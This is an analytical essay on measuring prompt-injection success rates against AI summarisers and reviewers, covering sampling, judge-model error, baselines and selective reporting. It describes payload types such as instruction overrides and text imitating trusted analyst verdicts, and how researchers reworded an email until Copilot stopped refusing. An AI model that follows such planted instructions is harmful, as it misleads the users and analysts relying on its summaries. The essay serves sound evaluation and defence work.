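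Yarkoni later broadened the argument in *The generalizability crisis*. He argues that psychologists also mean to generalise over tasks and research sites but rarely treat these as samples either, so their sweeping verbal claims have little connection to the quantities they calculated. The same criticism applies to a summariser test that uses one model, one pipeline and one wording of the payload, because each is a sample of one. Gibney's repeats did not vary the model, the pipeline or the wording.

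Lakens and colleagues object to the article in *There is no generalizability crisis* (2022), arguing that nobody can define the full set of ways to measure a psychological concept, so researchers cannot sample from it. They add that psychology already has good ways to evaluate generality, by trying to refute a claim or by gathering confirmation for it. The sampling objection is weaker for some summariser tests, because a company could list every email it received in March and draw 50 at random. But nobody can list every manipulation an attacker might think of, so a percentage "of all attacks" has no clear meaning.

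Donkin and colleagues object on different grounds in *Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories* (2021). They argue that generality comes from a theory that explains what the cases have in common, and that collecting observations in different settings won't produce one. They think extrapolating from past observations is especially risky in psychology because people change their behaviour as they learn. This is a fair warning against simply testing more emails. Gibney's explanation, that the weakness comes from merging the headers with the body under a bare instruction, predicts which other pipelines will fail, so a few well-chosen tests could refute it. But it doesn't provide a success rate, so anyone claiming that the attack works on 90 percent of business emails still needs a sample of them.

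### What repeats are good for

Single runs also have problems, some of which Larsen measured. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The table gives the percentage of requests whose label changed at least once across five runs at the same temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 12.0 |
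| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 18.6 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 |

Some of the changes at temperature 0 come from the judge, which occasionally gave different labels to identical answers. The changes clearly increase with temperature for every model except Qwen 3, where they level off after 0.3.

Larsen also checked how often a single run of Llama 3.1 8B gave a different label from the majority of five runs. It did so for 1.3 percent of requests at temperature 0 and 9.7 percent at temperature 1. Taking the majority of three runs reduced the error at temperature 1 to 5.2 percent. These figures are probably a little low, because the runs being tested were also among the five used to determine the majority. The study tested plain harmful requests on models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to larger models or to planted text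 in summaries. They are still a good reason not to trust one run per scenario at higher temperatures.

The instability also varied widely by type of request. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. 89 percent of requests for copyrighted text were unstable, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. An average over all requests would hide this difference, and so would a single run of each.

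Whether to spend a fixed budget on repeats depends on what the researcher wants to know. By the variance formula, running as many scenarios as possible once each gives the most precise estimate of α. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) defines its unsafe rate as an average over several responses to each prompt, but uses one response per prompt in its safety audit. Using one response is suitable for estimating an overall rate and avoids counting repeats as separate evidence, but it cannot distinguish attack A, which fails some of the time in every scenario, from attack B, which always fails in certain scenarios. A defender would want to know which it is, since the scenarios where B fails might show how to stop it.

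Running many scenarios a few times each would serve both purposes. If the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.9, 17 scenarios run three times each provide about as much evidence as 18 independent trials. Five scenarios run ten times each take almost the same number of runs but provide only as much evidence as about 5.5 independent trials. Three runs per scenario are also enough to expose an attack like A, which would give mixed results in about half of the 17 scenarios.

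## What counts as a manipulated summary?

These calculations assume that each run is clearly a success or a failure. This is easy to judge when a system outputs only a label, such as "spam" or "not spam", because the attacker either gets the desired label or doesn't. It is harder to judge for a summary, which can mislead by stating a falsehood, omitting a fact the reader needed, softening a warning, or emphasizing something minor. AI summaries also do this without an attacker, so a researcher has to decide how large a change counts as manipulation and show that the payload caused it.

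### One set of summaries, two success rates

The choice of criterion explains the gap between 0.00 and 0.96 in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang's study of security logs. Companies log activity on their networks, and some use a language model to help analysts read the logs. Visitors choose some of the text in a log entry, such as the web address they request or the user name they try. An intruder can therefore put a payload in the record of the intrusion.

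Pandey and Bhujang tested gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, at temperature 0 on three tasks: labelling a log, summarising it and recommending a response. For each task they generated 200 artificial logs, 120 of them recording an attack, and added a payload to one field of each malicious log. The three tasks, four types of payload and four levels of defence made 48 conditions, each with 120 malicious logs.

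A direct override tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions. A persona hijack is written as if it came from someone in authority. Context manipulation imitates the layout of trusted text, so that the log appears to end and an analyst's verdict appears to begin. An obfuscated payload disguises an instruction as encoded data. The table gives the percentage of malicious logs on which each type succeeded when the model had no defences.

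| Type of payload | Log labelled benign | Summary with an explicit "benign" label | Summary manipulated, broader criterion | Unsafe recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct override | 0 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Persona hijack | 68 | 7 | 49 | 34 |
| Context manipulation | 17 | 0 | 96 | 39 |
| Obfuscated payload | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two summary columns cover the same summaries, judged by different criteria. Under context manipulation, none of them had an explicit "benign" label, but about 115 out of 120 omitted the attack, softened its description or concluded that no action was necessary. The broader criterion is closer to what matters, because an analyst who reads that an attempted break-in was routine traffic will probably move on, even if the summary never uses the word "benign".

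The broader criterion is also vaguer. Its formal definition covers summaries that accept the planted instruction, omit the attack or reach a false benign judgement. Softening appears only in the discussion of the results, without a threshold for how much counts. The strict criterion is also less clear than it looks. Pandey and Bhujang illustrate context manipulation with a summary that describes an attack on a database as routine traffic classified as benign. That seems to be an explicit label, yet the strict success rate for this type of payload was 0.00 at every level of defence.

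Telling the model that the log fields were untrusted data reduced context manipulation of summaries from 96 to 75 percent, and also filtering out suspicious phrases reduced it to 27 percent. Replacing the filter with fixed output templates gave 38 percent. Direct overrides never got a malicious log labelled benign, with or without defences. Pandey and Bhujang had built a simulated analyst from earlier published results, and it predicted that direct overrides would succeed 92 percent of the time on the undefended model.

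The study has no control in which the model read the malicious logs without a payload. The obfuscated payloads are a partial substitute. They succeeded in 0 percent of cases on every task, which suggests that gpt-4o-mini rarely overlooks an attack when it isn't manipulated.

### Facts, similarity scores and human readers

A researcher can avoid much of this vagueness by checking for an exact fact, as Gibney did with the false invoice amount. This works well when the payload is meant to insert a specific falsehood, but it can't detect a softened warning. A simple text search would also count a summary as manipulated if it quoted the false amount to warn the reader about it.

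Similarity scores seem to offer a more general solution. The researcher summarises a document with and without the payload and measures how much the two summaries differ. Verma and Yadav (2025) did this in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* with about 140 pairs of web pages. In each pair, one page had an instruction hidden in its code. They used ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order, and SBERT, which compares numerical representations of their meaning. Both scores rise with similarity. Verma and Yadav also read the summaries of the altered pages to decide which attacks had worked.

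| | Llama 4 Scout | Gemma 9B IT |
|---|---|---|
| Average ROUGE-L | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Average SBERT similarity | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Manipulated, according to manual check | 41 (29%) | 22 (16%) |

The attacks worked almost twice as often on Llama as on Gemma, but the two models' similarity scores barely differ. Llama's summaries appear to have changed slightly more than Gemma's when measured by ROUGE-L, and slightly less when measured by SBERT. Most of the attacks failed on both models, so the low ROUGE-L scores must largely reflect ordinary variation in wording. To separate that variation from manipulation, the researchers would have needed to compare two summaries of the same clean page.

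Similarity scores also give little weight to small changes that matter. If a payload changes only the invoice amount in a 50-word summary, the other 49 words stay the same and ROUGE-L is 0.98. One of Verma and Yadav's payloads made the model write like a pirate, which changes far more words but would be obvious to any reader.

Human readers can tell these cases apart if they know what to look for. Khodayari and Acharya tested planted instructions on a web-page summariser and checked by hand whether the model followed the instruction instead of summarising the page. They separately recorded whether the model pointed out the injection, since a reader who gets a warning is much less likely to be misled. The first check works for payloads that give the model a different task, but less well for a payload that changes one figure in an otherwise normal summary.

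Verma and Yadav looked for signs of manipulation only in summaries of pages they knew contained a payload, which may have biased them toward finding some. A fairer method would mix in summaries of clean pages without telling the people reading them which were which.

### Model judges

Hiring people to read thousands of outputs is expensive, so researchers often use another language model as the judge. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) tested such judges on jailbreaks. They used one judge model to select responses it considered harmful, then had people label 6,642 of them. The people considered only 1,437 harmful, or 22 percent. On a balanced sample of these responses, four other judge models were right only slightly more than half the time.

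A judge could get that result and still be accurate overall, because the selection left out the easy cases. A response that plainly refused a request would rarely have got past the first judge, so the remaining responses at least looked harmful. These cases still matter for a reported success rate, since every response that a judge wrongly calls harmful adds to the rate.

An attacker who makes many attempts gives the judge many chances to be wrong. If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless responses and an attack produces 300 independent ones, the judge will flag at least one about 95 percent of the time. A researcher who counts any flagged response as a success could report a success rate of about 95 percent for an attack that never works. Using several judges doesn't solve the problem, because Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their judges agreed almost unanimously and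 were consistently wrong.

A model judge usually has to read the source to decide whether a summary is faithful. The source includes the payload, which might manipulate the judge as well.

### The arithmetic of judge error

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of a judge's mistakes. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of manipulated summaries that the judge correctly flags, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of faithful summaries that it wrongly flags. If the true success rate is α, the expected reported rate is

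TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Suppose an attack works 80 percent of the time, and the judge catches every manipulated summary but also flags half of the faithful ones. The expected measured success rate is then 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 90 percent. Ten out of ten trials would be counted as successes 35 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent with a perfect judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which a judge approves everything and so reports 100 percent whatever the true rate.

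If the judge's error rates are known, a researcher can solve the formula for the true rate:

α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This correction isn't much use by itself when the score is perfect. If TPR is 1 and the reported rate is 100 percent, the corrected rate is also 100 percent, however many faithful summaries the judge flags. The effect of those false positives appears when the researcher applies the formula to the lower bound. Ten successes in ten independent trials give a lower bound of 74 percent with a perfect judge. The bound falls to 71 percent if the FPR is 10 percent, and to 48 percent if it is 50 percent. If the judge wrongly flags three quarters of faithful summaries, ten successes in ten trials are compatible with an attack that never works.

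A judge that misses manipulated summaries has the opposite effect. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) used a model to judge whether AI-written peer reviews had found an error planted in a paper. The model correctly answered "no" for 99.9 percent of reviews of unaltered papers, but recognised only 86.8 percent of successful detections. If a judge of manipulated summaries had the same error rates, an attack that always worked would score about 87 percent on average, and would get ten out of ten in only about a quarter of ten-summary tests. A perfect score from such a judge would be strong evidence that the summaries were manipulated, because the judge would almost never flag a faithful one.

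Researchers normally estimate the two error rates by comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that the correction becomes unreliable when TPR − FPR is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies errors in the estimates. TPR − FPR can also vary with the model being judged. For the same judge on biology questions, it was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same error rates for both models made the less accurate model appear more accurate.

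A judge's overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, an attack works half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on both. But the judge makes more false positives on one system and misses more successes on the other, so the expected measured success rates are 60 and 46 percent. Similarly, a judge that performs well on ordinary summaries may be less accurate on summaries altered by an attack.

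### Judges that change their minds

A model judge running at a temperature above 0 can also give different verdicts on the same output. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) measured this effect for four jailbreaking methods, five target models and two judge models. In their example, seven of ten responses are clearly harmful and three are borderline, and the judge labels each borderline response harmful half the time. The success rate is 100 percent if the judge labels all three borderline responses harmful and 70 percent if it labels none of them harmful. Each of those results has a one in eight chance of occurring.

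Monteuuis and colleagues then required the judge to call a jailbreak harmful ten times in a row instead of once. This lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations they tested. One method fell from 96 to 80 percent. When they set the judge's temperature to 0, requiring ten verdicts made no difference. When they raised it to 1, success rates fell by 15 to 54 points. The largest drop, from 86 to 32 percent, occurred under the ten-verdict rule. They write in the introduction that a higher judge temperature inflates success rates, but in their results it lowered them.

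The size of these effects is uncertain because the paper gives the number of test prompts as ten in one place and 1,000 in another. Their direction makes sense, because requiring ten "harmful" verdicts gives an inconsistent judge more chances to return a different one. If a judge calls a response harmful 95 percent of the time, ten independent verdicts will all be "harmful" only about 60 percent of the time.

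Monteuuis and colleagues recommend requiring more than five verdicts for an unbiased estimate. Requiring all the verdicts to agree filters out borderline cases that passed by luck, but it also rejects harmful responses that the judge occasionally gets wrong, so the lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate. A majority vote would reduce the noise without making the criterion so much stricter. Neither approach would correct a judge that makes the same mistake every time, and setting the temperature to 0 only makes its mistakes consistent.

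Monteuuis and colleagues also gave 20 harmless prompts to two Anthropic models ten times each at temperature 0, the setting Gibney used for ten runs. The answers from Claude Haiku 4.5, the model in Gibney's summariser, were identical 98.5 percent of the time, compared with 58.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gibney's ten runs were therefore probably nearly identical.

### What would have happened without the payload?

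Even a perfect judge can't tell whether the payload caused an output to favour the attacker. To find out, a researcher needs control runs without the payload, like Gibney's ten. If 95 percent of the control outputs already favour the attacker, a 100 percent success rate means the payload added only five percentage points. At that baseline, all ten outputs in a ten-run test would favour the attacker about 60 percent of the time even if the payload did nothing.

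AI peer review provides real examples. A reviewer gives a model a submitted paper and asks for a written assessment and a score, and some authors hide instructions in their papers to get a higher score. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, tested this on 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Ten models reviewed the papers with no hidden instruction, with one requesting high scores, and with one requesting low scores. The table shows the percentage of scores that were at least a borderline accept for six of the models.

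| Model | No payload | Request for high scores | Request for low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium | 99 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85 | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 54 | 100 | 0 |
| Ministral 8B | 89 | 90 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 17 | 13 |

Four models reached 100 percent, but the payload's contribution ranged from one percentage point for Mistral Medium to 46 for GPT-5 mini. Human reviewers gave favourable scores 43 percent of the time. Comparing the manipulated reviews with those human scores would attribute 57 points to the payload for all four models, but much of that difference arises because the models give favourable scores more often than humans even without the payload.

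The request for high scores had little effect on Mistral Medium because its scores were already so favourable that they had almost no room to rise, so this result doesn't show that the model resisted the attack. The request for low scores reduced the favourable share from 99 percent to 0. Ministral would also have looked almost immune if Keuper had tested only the request for high scores, which raised the rate by one point, but the request for low scores lowered it by 47. A test of summarisers has the same problem if the attacker's goal is something that summaries often do anyway, such as leaving out a minor warning. A better test would use a goal that the summariser would almost never reach without the attack.

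A high success rate without any attack can also mean that the criterion for success is wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a jailbreaking study in which unaltered "harmful" requests succeeded 31 to 52 percent of the time, depending on the model. Some of these requests were harmless, including one for advice on using adult dating apps. A model does nothing wrong by answering that request, so getting it to answer should not count as a successful attack.

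Keuper also compared the summary section of each AI review with those written by human reviewers, using a numerical measure of similarity in meaning. The payloads had little effect on this measure. A hidden request may change a review's score while leaving its description of the paper intact, but the measure might also miss a summary that had become slightly more flattering.

Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, got a weaker result with GPT-5 mini, one of the models that reached 100 percent in Keuper's test. General hidden instructions raised its ratings only modestly, while instructions aimed at particular parts of the review had a larger effect. Zhu and colleagues had told the model to look critically for weaknesses and given it example papers for each possible score, which may have made its ratings harder to shift.

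The counting method may also matter, because Keuper's percentages depend on whether a score crosses the line between 5, a borderline reject, and 6, a borderline accept. If 46 percent of papers had a score of 5 and the payload moved them all to 6, the favourable share would rise from 54 to 100 percent while the average score rose by less than half a point. Keuper found larger shifts, but readers couldn't tell that from the final percentage alone.

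Teo and colleagues tested four AI review systems on 50 rejected papers, most of them originally submitted to ICLR. They had another model estimate a score from the text of each review, and recorded the scores that three of the systems gave the papers directly. All figures are averages on ten-point scales.

| Review system | Estimated from text, clean | Estimated from text, with payload | Own score, clean | Own score, with payload |
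|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLR | 7.30 | 8.00 | 6.44 | 6.70 |
| LLM-Review | 6.88 | 9.30 | – | – |
| AI Reviewer | 7.16 | 7.88 | 6.68 | 8.00 |
| AgentReview | 5.51 | 7.19 | 5.68 | 6.11 |

Without any payload, three of the four systems gave these rejected papers average scores above 6, and AgentReview's fell between 5 and 6. If success meant only a favourable review, many of the papers would have counted as successes before any attack.

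Which system the payload affected more also depends on how the reviews are scored. AgentReview's own scores rose by 0.43 points and AI Reviewer's by 1.32, but the scores estimated from the review text rose by 1.68 and 0.72, respectively. Teo and colleagues suggest that AgentReview's own scores changed little because they rarely leave the range from 4 to 6. A researcher who looked only at those scores would have missed most of the change in the text of its reviews.

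MLR, which Teo and colleagues designed, had the smallest average change on both measures. It detected the planted text in 8 of the 50 papers and usually treated it as a serious ethical violation, which probably lowered those papers' scores. Its own scores changed by an average of 0.26 points, but the standard deviation was 1.85, so some papers' scores changed by much more than the average.

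## How does the choice of scenarios affect the rate?

With a sound judge and a clean control, a reader can trust the results for the scenarios tested, but still doesn't know why the researcher chose them. A researcher demonstrating an attack usually picks a document and a goal that suit it, targets a weakly protected summariser, adjusts the payload until it works, and reports the final set. These steps make sense for finding a flaw, but together they can produce a 100 percent success rate for an attack that would often fail elsewhere.

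### How a demonstration takes shape

Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* (2026) describes this process unusually openly. The security company tested whether text in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant add an attacker's message to its summary. Copilot recognised the planted instruction in the first email and refused to summarise it. The researchers then made the email longer and more natural. With this version, Outlook's "Summarize" button sometimes produced a normal summary that ignored the instruction, and the chat pane beside the message usually remained cautious. Copilot in Teams was the most likely to add the attacker's text. If Permiso had reported only the longer email in Teams, the attack would have looked much more reliable than it was.

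Gibney fixed his success criteria before his ten runs, so he couldn't redefine success afterwards. But he could still have tuned the payload before the runs, and he doesn't say how many versions he tried before settling on one.

Four practices can raise a reported rate or make it look better supported than it is, and they have different effects.

| Practice | Example | What to expect on new scenarios |
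|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy scenarios | Testing only summarisers without protections | The same rate on similar scenarios, a lower one on harder ones |
| Tuning on the reported scenarios | Rewriting the payload until it works on five emails, then reporting those five | Usually a lower rate, by an unknown amount |
| Dropping failures | Trying 30 emails and reporting the 12 that worked | About 40 percent |
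| Presenting variants of one template as different scenarios | Changing the names and dates in one email to make fifty | Anything, since the result rests on little more than one scenario |

### Easy scenarios

*When the Spec Sheet Lies*, the study of AI-generated compliance documents, covers enough combinations of task and goal to show how much the choice of scenario matters. Its 3,000 runs with a payload involved six kinds of paperwork and five goals: overriding the task, omitting information, falsifying it, breaking the required format and leaking confidential details. That makes 30 combinations, with about 100 runs each if the researchers divided them evenly.

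| Runs counted | Success rate by runs |
|---|---|
| All 3,000 | 65.1% |
| All predictive maintenance | 64.0% |
| Predictive maintenance, falsification | 97% |
| Predictive maintenance, omission | 27% |
| GPT-4o, falsification | 100% |

Payloads meant to remove information failed 73 percent of the time on the same maintenance task that produced the 97 percent rate. Reported alone, the 97 percent would look secure, since 97 successes in 100 independent runs give an exact lower confidence bound of 92 percent. A paper that tested only falsification on GPT-4o could have reported 100 percent, although falsification succeeded in only 45 percent of runs on Claude Sonnet.

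Repeating the test on similar documents would probably give a rate close to 97 percent again, so it would not expose the problem. If every combination had a true rate of 65.1 percent, even the best of 30 would almost never reach 97 successes in 100 independent runs by chance. The runs were not fully independent, because each task used only five documents, which AI models had written from templates. But falsification was the most successful goal for all six tasks, with rates from 74 to 97 percent, so it probably is easier than the other goals.

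The overall figure of 65.1 percent also depends on the researchers' choices. It combines all five goals, whereas an attacker would probably choose the one that works best. It also combines payloads placed in the source document, which succeeded in 57.0 percent of runs, with payloads added to the end of the prompt, which succeeded in 73.2 percent. An attacker who can write only in the source can't add to the prompt, so 57.0 percent is the better figure for indirect prompt injection.

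### Twenty wordings and five scenarios

Tuning can produce a perfect score by luck. Suppose a payload succeeds in 60 percent of scenarios in the target population. Its chance of succeeding in all five randomly drawn scenarios is 0.6^5, or 8 percent. A researcher who tries 20 such wordings, each on a new draw of five scenarios, finds at least one that goes five for five with probability

1 − (1 − 0.6^5)^20,

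or about 80 percent. The researcher can then publish that wording with a 100 percent success rate. On new scenarios it should still succeed only 60 percent of the time.

Most researchers would try every wording on the same five scenarios, which can lower the chance that at least one wording gets a perfect score. If all 20 wordings succeed and fail on the same scenarios, the chance stays at 8 percent, however many are tried. If the wordings succeed independently and the scenarios are equally difficult, the chance is 80 percent, as before. Most real cases probably lie in between. For example, suppose each wording works 90 percent of the time on easy scenarios and 30 percent on hard ones, and half the scenarios in the target population are easy. The chance that at least one of the 20 gets a perfect score is then about 55 percent.

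*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) describes the same effect for companies that test several versions of a model and publish the best. The more alike the versions are, the less picking the best one inflates the result. In the paper's examples, picking the best of 27 similar versions calls for the same correction as picking the best of 5 to 19 independent ones.

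But when wordings are tested on the same five scenarios, an unusually easy or hard set affects all their scores. In the example with easy and hard scenarios, all five are easy about 3 percent of the time, and about 12 of the 20 wordings then get a perfect score. Those 12 results would seem to strongly confirm one another, even though they all benefited from the same easy set.

A reader who knows that the researcher tried 20 wordings can correct for this by dividing the 5 percent error allowance by 20 (a Bonferroni correction). This lowers the exact bound for five successes in five random scenarios from 55 to 30 percent. The correction is valid however similar the wordings are, but only if the researcher fixed all 20 in advance. In practice, researchers look at why one wording failed and rewrite it, so the last version may be fitted to those five scenarios. Yang and Chen's guarantee also excludes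 this kind of adaptation.

If the researcher doesn't disclose how many wordings they tried, a reader can still calculate how many would undermine the claim, much as Yang and Chen do for leaderboards. Ten successes in ten random scenarios support the claim that a payload works more than half the time if the researcher tried no more than 52 independent wordings. Five successes in five scenarios support it only if the researcher tried a single wording.

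Selecting the best of several results can raise a score even when the options are identical. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes, let some companies test several models privately and publish only the best score. In a simulation for *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also submitted several models to the real leaderboard and found that picking the best score could bring an advantage even when the models were identical.

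Tuning can also find a payload that really is better. Suppose ten of the 20 wordings have a true success rate of 60 percent and the other ten 90 percent. A wording that succeeds in all five randomly chosen scenarios has an 88 percent chance of being one of the better ten. The researcher can't tell from those five results whether the payload is better or succeeded by luck, but can find out by testing it on new scenarios.

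### The best of many attempts

A researcher can also select among a model's responses, as in the jailbreaking comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined. Generation Exploitation scored 0.89 using the best of 392 responses per request, while Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) scored 0.31 using one response per request. With 392 tries, even a 1 percent chance per try gives a 98 percent chance of at least one success.

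GCG runs a 500-step search for a string of characters to add to a request, then generates one response using the final string. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and collects eight responses under each of 49 settings that control how the model picks its words, for a total of 392. Because the number of attempts differs so much, the two scores don't show which method is more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 attempts, using strings from different steps of its search.

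To test whether the settings themselves made a difference, the researchers gave 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models and collected 49 responses to each request under every setting. A single response succeeded about 20 percent of the time under nearly all settings, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made success less likely for many requests, but raised it from practically impossible to unlikely for others.

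The same average success rate per attempt can therefore lead to very different results after many attempts. If a fifth of requests always succeed and the rest never do, 49 attempts at each still give a success rate of 20 percent. If each attempt at any request has a 20 percent chance of success, 49 attempts raise the rate to almost 100 percent.

Repeating a request can work nearly as well as a purpose-built attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a temperature of 2, and 83 percent succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaking methods in an earlier study scored 88 percent on the same model, though that study used a different judge.

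CAISI's *Technical Blog*, by staff of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, includes a similar test of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for its user. The test used planted text to try to make the agent perform five malicious tasks. The average success rate was 57 percent with one attempt and 80 percent with 25. If every attempt had a 57 percent chance of success, 25 attempts would have brought the rate to nearly 100 percent, so some attacks must have had almost no chance.

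Counting the best of many attempts is legitimate when a real attacker could keep trying and needs only one success. The researcher should then report the number of attempts beside the rate and compare the attack with the same number of plain repetitions.

### Failures that never reach the report

Organisers of public hacking contests record failed attempts, so the contests show how many failures can precede a success. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which teams wrote emails to an AI email assistant to make it send an unauthorised email. At some levels, a simulated user had asked the assistant for a summary. Fewer than 1 percent of the 370,724 submissions in the main phase succeeded. Teams that got past a defence had made on average 89 to 506 submissions before their first success, depending on the defence. Any of these teams could have published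 only its successful email and truthfully reported one success in one scenario.

Abdelnabi and colleagues warn that the share of submissions that succeed reflects both how hard a target is and how much effort people put into it. They therefore also report the share of teams that succeeded. At a level where teams had to steal a figure from another email, 60 percent got past a text classifier, but only 17 percent got past all the defences combined.

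*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Participants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate was 3.2 percent of attempts and 12.8 percent of submissions, so leaving out the unsubmitted attempts quadrupled it, and reporting only the successes would have raised it to 100 percent.

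The organisers later assembled 2,679 of the successful attacks into a benchmark, and this selection raised the success rate. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro had succeeded in 8.5 percent of attempts during the contest, but 45 percent of the benchmark attacks worked on it. Attacks still often failed when the organisers reran them on the same model they had originally worked on, so some of the original successes were partly luck.

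### Variants of one template

A researcher can turn one invoice email into fifty by changing the names and dates. An attack that works on one version will probably work on the rest, so the formula for repeated runs applies too. If the correlation between versions is 0.9, the fifty emails provide about as much evidence as 1.1 independent scenarios.

Large benchmarks can have a similar problem. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies prompt injections along nine dimensions, such as whether the user can see the planted text, whether it relates to the user's topic, and whether it takes effect only under some condition. Each dimension has two categories, so there are 144 possible pairs of categories from different dimensions. Nine benchmarks together left about 19 of these pairs (13 percent) untested, and most of the benchmarks individually covered only a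 small part of the range. Chang and colleagues warn that thousands of samples may test only a handful of distinct properties. The six emails in the X-Labs follow-up varied mainly in visibility, one of the nine dimensions.

Removing exact duplicates helps, but not enough, because differently worded attacks can work the same way. It reduced the 461,640 submissions from both phases of the LLMail-Inject contest to 208,095. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, merged twenty public datasets into 444,498 distinct attack instructions, then classified thousands of them by how they tried to influence the model. Most combined several techniques, but these belonged to only a few of six basic mechanisms.

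### The case for hand-picked scenarios

Hand-picking scenarios lets researchers find failures with fewer tests. In a contest where fewer than 1 percent of deliberate attacks succeeded, a researcher testing random payloads might have needed hundreds of runs to find one that worked. Starting with a weak target also makes sense, because an attack that fails there will probably fail against stronger defences.

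One working example can be enough to get a flaw fixed. Permiso reported its findings to Microsoft on 23 January 2026. Microsoft reproduced the behaviour within five days and finished rolling out a fix on 11 March, without needing to know how often the attack worked on a random email. Likewise, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* emphasises that participants in the contest described by Dziemian and colleagues found at least one successful attack on each of the 13 models, a finding that doesn't depend on a random sample of attacks.

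Real attackers also choose their scenarios. Someone who sends a fraudulent email can write the whole message and tune the payload on a copy of the summariser. Researchers therefore have good reason to tune their attacks, since a test with an average email and an untuned payload could understate the danger. But an attacker usually can't choose the victim's software, the summariser's instructions or the other messages in the inbox. If a researcher controls all of these, the resulting rate may not carry over to a system the researcher didn't set up.

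### Turning a demonstration into a measurement

To support a claim about a rate, a researcher needs a sampling frame, which is a list of possible scenarios with a rule for drawing from it. For an invoice attack, the list might combine a month's supplier emails with three goals: changing an amount, removing a deadline and softening a warning. The researcher could then draw 50 combinations at random, or draw separately for each goal so that all three appear. Readers would know which scenarios the result describes, and could object if the range was too narrow.

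Few benchmark designers use random sampling. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that 17.1 percent used any random sampling, including 7.0 percent that used nothing else. Another 12.3 percent relied entirely on readily available data. They recommend random or stratified sampling (drawing separately from each category) and argue that a small, well-designed sample can be more informative than a larger one.

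The researcher should also set some scenarios aside before tuning the payload. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends that researchers who write prompts to label texts split their examples three ways: 10 to 20 percent to develop prompts, 40 to 60 percent to choose the best one, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent to measure its performance. They may not change the prompt after choosing it.

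For an attack with 50 scenarios, a researcher could use 10 to develop payloads, 25 to choose one and 15 for the final test. A payload with a true success rate of 60 percent would succeed in all 15 only about once in 2,000 tests. For a payload that did succeed in all 15, the exact lower bound on the success rate would be 82 percent, and it would need no correction for the number of wordings tried earlier. That bound would no longer hold if the researcher saw failures in the final test, rewrote the payload and tested it again on the same 15 scenarios.

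Attacks tuned on one set of scenarios can also work on others. CAISI staff and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks against an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. They used a random selection of office tasks to develop the attacks, then tried them on tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated environments, for travel, banking and workplace chat.

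Testing a payload on held-out scenarios doesn't show how well it works on hard cases if the held-out scenarios are all easy too. If a researcher tuned a payload on scenarios about falsified maintenance records and tested it on new scenarios of the same kind, the success rate might again be close to 97 percent.

A log of failed attempts would show how much selection took place. It should list every payload, scenario and system the researcher tried, including any abandoned before the formal test, and explain why each excluded one was left out. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their own case study because reanalysing existing logs was not enough. Problems of this kind are often impossible to correct afterwards unless the researchers recorded their data in fine detail. For a test as small as Gibney's, a log of a few sentences would be enough.

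## Does the result carry over to other models and products?

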